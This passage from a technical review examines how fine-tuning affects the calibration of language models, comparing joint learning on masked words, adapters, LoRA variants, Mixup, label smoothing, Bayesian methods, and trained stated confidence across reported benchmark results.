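Pre-training text clearly helps on the tweets, with or without distillation. On MNLI, the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On HellaSwag, the two kinds of text give the same result without distillation, while adding distillation lowers the ECE of JL-P but makes JL-D worse than full fine-tuning. The evidence for the general claim therefore comes mainly from one pair of datasets.

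Three other settings differed on the Quora task. The weight α on the masked-word loss was 4 for JL-P and 1 for JL-D, and JL-P kept its learning rate constant while the other methods lowered theirs during training. The penalty on large features is less of a concern. Its coefficient was a hundred times smaller in JL-P, so the penalty can't explain why JL-P was better calibrated.

Varying α gave the most direct evidence that features affect calibration. As α increased, the model's features stayed closer to their pre-trained values and its ECE fell, until a very large α began to hurt task performance. But a larger α also makes the model fit its labelled examples less closely, which could lower confidence on its own.

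Adapter size raises the same doubt. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) varied adapter size by changing the length of the compressed list inside each adapter from 1 to 1,024 numbers. The encoder was frozen throughout, but confidence kept rising as the adapters grew, even after accuracy had levelled off. Adapters may therefore help calibration mostly because small ones can't fit the training data very closely.

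Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned whole models without replacing the output layer. They put each input in a template with a blank, and the model answered by filling the blank with a word, as in pre-training. Confidence in wrong answers still rose throughout training, so keeping the form of the pre-training task is evidently not enough to prevent overconfidence.

### Confidence on outliers

He et al. plotted confidence histograms for the Quora models on the tweets and on WikiText passages. Adapters, LoRA, prefix tuning, pre-trained weight decay and JL-D reduced confidence on the outliers only slightly. Mixout and JL-P reduced it much more. The study gives these results as charts, without mean confidences, so the sizes of the improvements are hard to compare.

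Mixout lowered the model's confidence but also its accuracy, which was 83.7% on the tweets, 2.5 points below full fine-tuning, and varied considerably between runs. Only JL-P combined a large drop in confidence on outliers with accuracy close to that of full fine-tuning.

The weak results for LoRA and adapters count against a simple version of the forgetting argument, because these models keep every pre-trained weight of the encoder. The features that the classifier uses still change, though probably by less than under full fine-tuning.

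JL-D is harder to reconcile with the argument because its features separate outliers, yet it is still more confident on them than JL-P is. He et al. leave the reason open.

One possible reason is that the two methods preserve features for different kinds of text. JL-D keeps the features useful for predicting words in Quora questions, but its loss doesn't cover encyclopedia prose. JL-P does the reverse. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and Wei, 2024) reports a similar contrast in models that match images to text labels. Standard tuning made these models overconfident about new classes. Holding the trained classes near their original features kept confidence steady even though accuracy on those classes had improved, so the models became underconfident about them. The paper's remedy holds the features of unrelated labels in place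 and lets the trained classes move more freely, which improved calibration on both trained and new classes. The evidence comes from another kind of model, but it suggests that restricting a model on text outside the task can matter more than restricting it on the task.

### Testing on the text used for training

WikiText-103 is both the unlabelled training text for JL-P and the outlier set in the main histograms. The passages come from separate splits, and the classification layer never receives a label for any of them. But only JL-P is trained on encyclopedia articles during fine-tuning, so its low confidence on other encyclopedia articles might not carry over to other kinds of outliers.

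As a control, He and colleagues tested both joint-learning methods on passages from BookCorpus, which neither method used in fine-tuning. JL-D was again more confident than JL-P, so the advantage of JL-P is not limited to Wikipedia articles.

The control only partly addresses the objection, because BookCorpus was also part of RoBERTa's pre-training text. The control also doesn't show why WikiText helps. WikiText is from the pre-training phase and is far more varied than Quora questions, and He and colleagues mention both as reasons to expect a benefit. Joint training on varied prose written after RoBERTa's release would separate the two explanations, because the encoder would not have seen that text before.

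### Labelled tweets in the search for settings

The comparison between methods is also uneven. For joint learning, He and colleagues searched for the best settings using both in-domain and out-of-domain validation data, which for the Quora model included labelled tweets. The values they list for α, β and the share of masked words allow 288 combinations. For adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning, they tried only six learning rates and kept the one with the best in-domain accuracy.

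In the emotion-recognition study by Piccolo and colleagues, labels from the new source roughly halved the error that remained after temperature scaling on the original data. Without labelled tweets, a user couldn't have chosen JL-P's settings in the same way and might not get an ECE of 1.27. But the search for settings can't account for the whole result, because JL-D had the same advantage and its ECE was still 6.49.

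Noisy labels also make the figure harder to interpret. Suppose a random tenth of the tweet labels are wrong. A model whose answers match 86.5% of the labels would then be right on about 95.6% of the pairs (0.9 × 0.956 + 0.1 × 0.044 = 0.865). JL-P's mean confidence was at most 87.8%, so the model would be underconfident by about eight points, and choosing its settings on similarly noisy labels would have favored this underconfidence. The true share of wrong labels is uncertain, so it is unclear whether an ECE close to zero on TwitterPPDB is the right target.

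Low calibration error also doesn't show how a model reaches its answers. JL-D still predicts masked words, so it can generate text for a chosen label, and He and colleagues used this to diagnose the model. When prompted to generate a sentence that a premise entails, the SNLI model tended to copy the premise. For a contradiction, it changed an object or an adjective, for example replacing a French horn with a flute. Its ECE on SNLI was only 0.67, yet it may depend on the kind of shortcut that *The Reliability Paradox* found in other well-calibrated models.

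### Mixup and label smoothing

Remedies that make no attempt to protect pre-trained features provide a useful comparison. Mixup trains on blends of two examples. It combines their embeddings, the numbers that represent their words at the input, and their labels in the same proportion:

x′ = m x₁ + (1 − m) x₂ and y′ = m y₁ + (1 − m) y₂.

If m is 0.7 and the examples are a paraphrase and a non-paraphrase, the target is 70% paraphrase and 30% non-paraphrase. The model learns to give intermediate confidence to inputs that lie between its training examples.

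A version of Mixup by Seo Yeon Park and Cornelia Caragea had an ECE of 1.37 on MNLI, 3.96 on the tweets and 1.86 on HellaSwag. Only JL-P did better on the tweets, and Mixup beat all seven methods in the table on HellaSwag. Small differences mean little, because He and colleagues copied the Mixup figures from the original paper, which used a slightly different training set-up. Still, Mixup improved out-of-domain calibration more than most of the feature-preserving methods did, although it has a quite different aim.

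Label smoothing takes less computation but is less selective. Desai and Durrett found that it usually helped out of domain and hurt in domain. Chen's team partly explain this by examining right and wrong answers separately. They trained T5, a model that produces its answers as text, on MNLI. Smoothing lowered its mean confidence in wrong answers from 84% to 77%, but it also lowered confidence in right answers from 97% to 87%, so the model's confidence became no more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

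Chen and colleagues had more success with a second T5, trained on the first model's validation results to predict whether an answer was right. Confidence in wrong answers on MNLI fell to 46%, while confidence in right answers was still 85%. But the second model can lower confidence too much on unfamiliar text. For a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews and tested on film reviews, it cut mean confidence from 83% to 35%, although 70% of the answers were right. The ECE rose from 13.5 to 38.7.

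### Training for low confidence on distorted inputs

Kong and colleagues train the model directly to be uncertain about inputs unlike its training data. They have no real outliers to train on, so they make artificial ones. At each update, the method does the following:

1. Take a training example x, represented by its embeddings, and choose another example at random from the same batch.
2. Change each number in x by at most 0.0001, in the direction that brings its features closer to those of the other example. Give the result, x′, a mixed label, y′, with 90% of its own label and 10% of the other's.
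3. Make another copy, x″, by shifting x up to 0.001 per number in the direction that most increases the classification loss.
4. Update the model to classify x correctly, to match the mixed label on x′ and to spread its probability evenly on x″.

With q for the model's output probabilities and H for entropy, the loss is

L = −log q(y | x) + KL(y′ ‖ q(x′)) − H(q(x″)).

Subtracting the entropy rewards an even split between the labels. No sentence has exactly the embeddings of x″. The method assumes that a shift that greatly increases the loss leads away from real text. This idea comes from earlier research on inputs designed to fool networks.

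The table gives the ECE on familiar categories for BERT with ordinary fine-tuning and with four remedies.

| Training data | Ordinary | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Mixup | Distorted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 newsgroups | 9.24 | 4.42 | 4.35 | 5.98 | 3.69 |
| 20 newsgroups | 11.61 | 8.17 | 6.15 | 9.02 | 4.43 |
| 100 scientific fields | 6.81 | 3.63 | 4.35 | 4.72 | 3.24 |
| 134 scientific fields | 6.74 | 4.43 | 4.67 | 4.21 | 3.04 |
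| 8 Yahoo topics | 10.11 | 5.18 | 4.89 | 4.60 | 3.03 |
| 10 Yahoo topics | 10.54 | 4.24 | 3.61 | 5.18 | 3.42 |

The method had the lowest ECE of these in every row, and accuracy changed by less than half a point. Label smoothing also helped in domain, unlike in Desai and Durrett's tests, because these models were already overconfident on in-domain text.

Kong's team also tested the two added terms separately. For the model trained on 20 newsgroups and tested on film reviews, the NBAUCC rose from 21.7% to 55.4% with only the entropy term, 43.9% with only the mixed labels and 63.9% with both. On unseen newsgroups, the improvement was much smaller, and the mixed labels alone could account for most of it. An article on a new topic in a familiar style probably lies closer to the training data than anything the method creates.

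If the distortion is too small, the artificial outliers are almost real examples, and the model becomes underconfident on familiar text. If it is too large, the artificial outliers are too easy to recognise, and the model learns little from them about real outliers. Kong's team used the same settings on all six datasets, so they did not have to tune them for each kind of outlier.

This procedure can change all of BERT's weights and does nothing to protect the pre-trained features, so keeping those features isn't necessary for lower confidence on outliers. It's unclear whether the procedure works as well as JL-P, because the two studies share no test set. Kong and colleagues also didn't test out-of-domain inputs that have a correct label, such as the tweets. A model trained to give low confidence on distorted inputs could be underconfident on those.

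### Later tests of LoRA and its relatives

*HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) gives mixed support to the idea that freezing the encoder improves calibration. It compared LoRA with full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large on six tasks. LoRA had the lower ECE on four of them, including matching questions to answers (3.6 points against 7.2 for full fine-tuning). It had the higher ECE on film reviews (4.6 against 3.5) and on RTE (12.4 against 10.4).

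Another, more restricted variant fixed LoRA's A matrices at random values and used a small shared network to generate the B matrices. On judging whether sentences are grammatical, the ECE fell from 12.0 to 10.0 points, but the task score also fell, from 63.9 to 60.7. On film reviews, the ECE fell from 4.6 to 2.8 and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Longer training made calibration worse in every configuration tested, even when task scores were still improving.

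Too little learning can also damage calibration. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Steele (2026) measured a mean confidence of 96% for a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa on natural language inference and 76% to 80% for LoRA models. Despite their lower confidence, the LoRA models were worse calibrated, with an ECE of about 15 points compared with 1.8 for full fine-tuning. They were also much less accurate, and their learning rate was only a tenth of the one that He and colleagues chose for LoRA on the same task. The confidence and ECE figures come from a single run and apparently from training examples, so they are weak evidence about calibration on new text.

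*Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) kept the small set of added weights but learned a range of plausible values for them instead of one. On RoBERTa-large, this lowered the ECE from 6.8 to 3.5 points on RTE and from 5.1 to 2.7 on yes-or-no questions, compared with plain LoRA, at about the same accuracy. Both methods are light forms of fine-tuning, so the difference probably comes more from how they represent uncertainty than from how much of the encoder they preserve.

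None of these studies repeats the joint training on masked words, and their RoBERTa results cover only in-domain text. They therefore do not independently check JL-P's results on tweets and outliers, which are the most striking.

In studies of other kinds of model, calibration also tends to be worse when the model has drifted far from its starting point. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) tracked a model that matches images with text. Early in training, accuracy and calibration improved together while the outputs stayed close to those of the original model. Later, the outputs kept changing and calibration worsened, with little gain in accuracy. For models that write their answers, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found that a gentler training schedule reduced the damage to calibration but did not prevent it.

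It may be better to keep a model close to a version from early in training than to the pre-trained model. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses such an early version, which has learned much of the task but is not yet very overconfident. The method keeps later training near the early model's predictions and uses the uncertainty in its features. It outperformed other calibration methods on image classification and multiple-choice questions. It might help the Quora model less, because that model was already more confident on Wikipedia text than on Quora questions early in fine-tuning.

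## Unfamiliar inputs for models that write their answers

Most current language models write their answers instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes them as functions from text to text, pre-trained on massive and diverse data. The distinction between in-domain inputs, out-of-domain inputs and outliers depends on a label set and a known source of training data, so it has to change for these models.

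### What counts as unfamiliar

For a model pre-trained on a large share of public text, "in-domain" can only refer to the fine-tuning data. If someone fine-tunes such a model on school science questions, a law question is out-of-domain, but its answer may have appeared in the pre-training data.

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy before and after fine-tuning on several datasets. Accuracy rose from 91.2% to 91.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 38.7% to 84.2% on a new task of predicting the output of a randomly generated logic circuit. They argue that when fine-tuning adds as little as it did on ARC-Challenge, a test on another dataset mostly measures what the model learned in pre-training. Several of the tests described below have this weakness.

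The closest equivalent of an outlier is a question with no answer, such as "In what year did Belgium first land on the Moon?" Any year would be wrong, but the model can write that Belgium has never landed on the Moon, and testers can mark that response as right. A classifier has no correct answer to give for an outlier unless its builders add an extra class.

If testers read only the probabilities of the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test, the model again becomes a classifier with fixed labels, and its confidence can't fall below 25%. A question with four false options would then be an outlier in the original sense. The multiple-choice tests discussed here use questions with a right option, so they cover out-of-domain inputs but not outliers.

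### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers get a confidence from these models in three main ways:

- **Answer-token probability** is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. On a multiple-choice question this is a softmax over the letters, much like the output of a BERT-class classifier. In a variant called P(True), the model sees a proposed answer and a question about whether it is correct, and the confidence is the probability of "true".
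- **Stated confidence** is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "75%". It is text like any other output, so training can change it directly.
- **Probed confidence** comes from a small classifier, called a probe, that researchers train on the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer will be right. The language model itself doesn't change.

Answer-token probabilities can be extreme. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested a Qwen model that gave more than 99% confidence on 68.9% of the English questions, and only 65.6% of those answers were right. The best temperature was 8.7 for English and 10.9 for Arabic, far above the 1.1 to 2.8 Desai and Durrett fitted for RoBERTa. Another model, Jais, never gave more than 99% confidence. After temperature scaling its ECE was small, but its confidence was close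 to its average accuracy on almost every question. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was at most 60%.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared all three kinds. They sampled 100 answers to each question and calculated the share that were right, μ. Each method then had to predict that share from the question alone. The error is a form of the Brier score, the average of

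(s − μ)²,

where s is the predicted confidence. Zero is perfect. In this test P(True) asks whether the model can answer the question, without showing it an answer. The table covers two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Method | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Stated | 0.272 | 0.274 | 0.267 |
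| | P(True) | 0.170 | 0.042 | 0.152 |
| | Probe | 0.110 | 0.013 | 0.107 |
| Qwen3-8B | Stated | 0.246 | 0.467 | 0.272 |
| | P(True) | 0.325 | 0.601 | 0.342 |
| | Probe | 0.116 | 0.031 | 0.157 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Stated | 0.120 | 0.189 | 0.107 |
| | P(True) | 0.244 | 0.600 | 0.193 |
| | Probe | 0.103 | 0.026 | 0.146 |

On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had a larger error than the 0.311 expected from a random number between 0 and 1. The probes look much better, but they were trained on labelled questions and the other two methods were not. When Yang, Wu and colleagues also used labels to correct the stated confidence, gpt-oss-20b's corrected confidence beat its probe on six of the study's seven datasets and tied on the seventh.

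A probe is itself a classifier fitted to labelled examples, so it could fail on unfamiliar questions for the same reasons as a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Success on new questions from familiar datasets doesn't rule that out. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes earlier question-answering work in which a separate model learned to predict errors, and known out-of-domain examples made that model more useful. Someone without examples of the new text can't train a probe that way.

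### Questions that the model cannot answer

Models differ widely in how they handle false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) gave 110 false-premise questions to a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model declined to answer or corrected the premise on 30.9% of them and made up an answer to the other 69.1%. Three comparable models made up answers far less often. Based on the reported differences, their rates were about 26% for Gemma, 13% for Llama and 7% for Ministral. The on-device model was able to refuse but not unusually willing to, since it refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions. Its confidence on factual questions stayed near 100% almost regardless of accuracy, so it would give users little warning of a wrong answer.

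*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested fifteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, on several kinds of question. One kind was "unknowable" questions, which had a right answer that the model had no way to know. The models tended to report 25% confidence on these, the benchmark's "I don't know" level, and were right more often than that. The best-calibrated models were therefore slightly underconfident, which is nearly the opposite of the Quora model's behaviour on Wikipedia text.

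The contrast doesn't cleanly compare old and new models, because an unknowable question isn't an outlier. Such a question also looks like one that calls for a guess, and a model can learn from ordinary text or later training to report low confidence in guesses. Five of the fifteen models still had a worse Brier score over the whole benchmark than a model that guessed at random and always reported 25% confidence.

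### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Chat models go through instruction tuning, which trains a pre-trained model, or base model, to follow requests. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, to compare six models before and after instruction tuning. It also tests each instruction-tuned model with and without the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's text from the assistant's. The table gives the ECE of the answer-token probabilities in percentage points. This ECE covers the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one, so the figures aren't comparable with others in this reference.

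| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, no template | Instruction-tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Instruction tuning raised the ECE of every model, by 13.1 points on average, although it also raised average accuracy by 3.7 points. The template added another 2.7 points.

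This resembles He and colleagues' finding that a fairly well-calibrated pre-trained model becomes overconfident after further training, but it is weak evidence for their explanation. Instruction tuning changes the output probabilities directly as well as the features, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not measure the features. They cite two other explanations from earlier work. Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, often give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right. Training on human preferences can also concentrate probability on the preferred answer and reduce it for alternatives that might be correct. Either could make a model overconfident without damaging its features.

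A second experiment shows that the format alone can raise confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each instruction-tuned model a question and a possible answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared as the assistant's message in one version and as part of the user's message in the other. Confidence was higher in the assistant version by an average of 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 points with a stated percentage and 26.8 points with phrases such as "very high". Each model's weights were the same in both versions, so forgetting can't explain the difference.

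Stated confidence was poorly calibrated even before instruction tuning. When confidence was given as a percentage, the base models' ECE ranged from 17 to 52 points, compared with 41 to 71 for the tuned models with the template. Evidently, a model can be well calibrated on answer tokens and still be unable to write down a suitable confidence number.

### Training a model to state its confidence

That skill can be taught. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B as follows:

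1. Sample several answers to each training question and find the most common one.
2. Calculate the share of samples that agree with it.
3. Convert that share into a confidence, using how often answers with the same level of agreement turn out to be right.
4. Train the model to write the most common answer together with that confidence.

The training questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA. Before training, both models mostly reported confidence values such as 85%, 90% or 95%. Training lowered GPT-4.1-mini's ECE by an average of 57 points on new questions from the same three datasets. On GSM8K, ECE fell from 75 to 4 and the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 53% to 76%. Accuracy barely changed.

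Steyvers and colleagues then tested the models on datasets from three other domains, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (medicine) and LegalBench (law). Calibration improved there too, but by less. The models also learned a narrower skill than judging their own reliability in general. Training them to state a percentage did not reliably help them choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right, nor did training them to choose reliably improve their percentages. Training on both tasks helped more broadly.

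*CALIBER* used reinforcement learning instead, on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The model states one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. Training rewards the first for matching the share of sampled attempts that solve the problem, and the second for matching whether that answer is right. The table gives the ECE of the final confidence in percentage points. "Start" is the model before this training, and "answers only" is a model rewarded for right answers but not for calibration.

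| Model | Training | Mathematics (in-domain) | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Start | 20.8 | 41.9 | 27.6 | 72.0 |
| | Answers only | 21.1 | 60.9 | 31.7 | 78.9 |
| | CALIBER | 2.8 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 29.6 |
| 30B | Start | 13.7 | 24.8 | 29.8 | 88.7 |
| | Answers only | 16.2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 94.2 |
| | CALIBER | 2.2 | 2.5 | 11.1 | 39.9 |

Rewarding only right answers hardly changed the 7B model's ECE on mathematics but raised it by 19 points on GPQA, so an in-domain test would have missed most of the damage to calibration. CALIBER's training transferred well to GPQA and TriviaQA but less well to SimpleQA, where both models were right only about 5% of the time.

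One of the competing methods shows how a low in-domain ECE can mislead. It trains the model to state a confidence only before it answers. At 30B it had an ECE of 2.3 on mathematics, almost as good as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 50.8%, no better than guessing. Its accuracy and ECE on each dataset fit a model that reports about 80% on every question:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Gap from 80.5% | Reported ECE |
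|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.8% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 19.1 | 19.0 |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 18.4 | 18.3 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 75.6 | 75.6 |

The model seems to have learned its average success rate on the training problems and repeated it everywhere. CALIBER's confidence, however, varied with the question, and its AUROC at 30B was 79.7% on mathematics and 85.7% on TriviaQA.

Both studies show that stated confidence can improve in domains the training didn't cover. They provide little evidence about whether pre-trained features carry the missing uncertainty, because the stated confidence is itself a trained output. Training might teach the model to use information it already had, give it new information, or simply make it state lower numbers.

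### LoRA and a change of subject

Tests of LoRA on multiple-choice questions come closer to the claim about features, because LoRA leaves the pre-trained weights frozen and testers read the confidence from the answer tokens. Freezing the weights doesn't prevent overconfidence. When Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned a model with LoRA on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 51.3%, but the average cross-entropy loss rose from 1.75 to 4.76 because the model became far more confident in its wrong answers. An even split between four options would give a loss of 1.39.

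In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) introduced the test that most later papers follow. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and tested it on two similar datasets, ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy, and on four subject areas of MMLU. Between OpenBookQA and the MMLU subjects, accuracy fell from 78.7% to between 37.4% and 48.3%, and ECE rose from 16.1 points to between 34.2 and 38.4.

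Their remedy, Laplace-LoRA, treats the added weights as uncertain. Ordinary training finds one set of values, θ̂, although many nearby values may fit the data about equally well. The method approximates the plausible values by a normal distribution,

θ ~ N(θ̂, Σ).

The spread Σ is large in directions where changing the weights barely affects the fit to the training data. The logits for an input x then have a distribution too:

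logits ~ N(f(x), J Σ Jᵀ),

where f(x) is the trained model's logits and J measures how strongly each logit depends on each added weight. The method samples logits from this distribution and averages the resulting probabilities.

Suppose a two-option question has a logit gap of 4.6, which gives a confidence of 99%. If the gap varies across plausible weights with a standard deviation of 1, the average confidence is still about 98%. If the standard deviation is 5, it falls to about 80%. Two inputs with the same logit gap can therefore have different confidence, which can't happen under temperature scaling.

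In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a newer method that learns the uncertainty during training. The table combines their results with the plain-LoRA figures from Yang, Robeyns and colleagues. BLoB is another method that learns a distribution over LoRA's weights. All figures are ECE in percentage points.

| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
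|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 16.1 | 22.2 | 15.8 | 34.2 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 9.4 | 6.3 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 14.5 | 12.8 | 23.9 | 17.6 |
| BLoB | 3.8 | 9.6 | 5.5 | 12.6 | 22.3 | 25.3 | 16.4 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.9 |

Every method helped, but none made the model well calibrated on the four MMLU subjects. Temperature scaling averaged 18.2 points on them, compared with 17.2 for Laplace-LoRA, 19.2 for BLoB and 15.2 for Bayesian-LoRA. Temperature scaling therefore achieved most of the improvement by adjusting a single number.

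The comparison with plain LoRA is rough. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, but accuracy on engineering was 41.2% for plain LoRA and 44.4% with temperature scaling, so the two rows must come from different versions of the fine-tuned model. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which may explain part of Bayesian-LoRA's lead.

Samplawski and colleagues similarly conclude from tests with Qwen3 models that temperature scaling on a validation set is probably simpler for someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier. The Bayesian methods helped most when training data were scarce, and their advantage disappeared as the training set grew. When Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical images, plain LoRA stayed confident in its wrong answers while most of the Bayesian methods became more uncertain, but temperature scaling was again competitive.

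Laplace-LoRA is relevant to the claim about features because it improves calibration without changing the fine-tuned weights, so any damage that fine-tuning did to the features is still there. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues note that the method of He and colleagues looks for better weights, while their own estimates the uncertainty around given weights. They add that the joint training on masked words applies only to BERT-like models. A model that writes text could instead keep training to predict the next word of ordinary prose during fine-tuning, but none of these LoRA studies tests that.

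### Better features or a better treatment of uncertainty

*Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) makes an argument close to that of He and colleagues. LoRA's updates tend to collapse towards a single direction, even when the adapter has room for eight. The paper argues that this squeezes different inputs together in the features, so the output layer can no longer tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The proposed adapter has the form

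ΔW = UΛVᵀ,

where the columns of U are at right angles to one another, as are those of V. This keeps the update spread over several directions. The full method adds an output layer with a distribution over its weights, followed by a Laplace step.

The experiments include versions with only some of these parts, so readers can separate the adapter's effect from that of modelling uncertainty. All of them use Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on OpenBookQA. The figures are ECE in percentage points.

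| Adapter | Uncertainty about the weights | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | MMLU chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | None | 8.3 | 10.3 | 28.7 |
| Orthogonal | None | 8.6 | 8.4 | 26.3 |
| LoRA | Laplace | 7.4 | 5.1 | 11.7 |
| Orthogonal | Laplace | 6.0 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Orthogonal | Full method | 2.3 | 3.9 | 10.3 |

On chemistry, changing the adapter alone lowered the ECE by only 2.4 points, about as much as results varied between runs. Adding the Laplace step to ordinary LoRA lowered it by 17 points, and with that step, the choice of adapter made almost no difference. The adapter may matter more in domain, where the full method did best.

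These results fit Liu and colleagues' view that features that keep inputs apart do little to improve confidence estimates unless the output layer responds to distance. They don't show that features are irrelevant, because the orthogonal adapter changes the shape of LoRA's update but doesn't hold the features at their pre-trained values.
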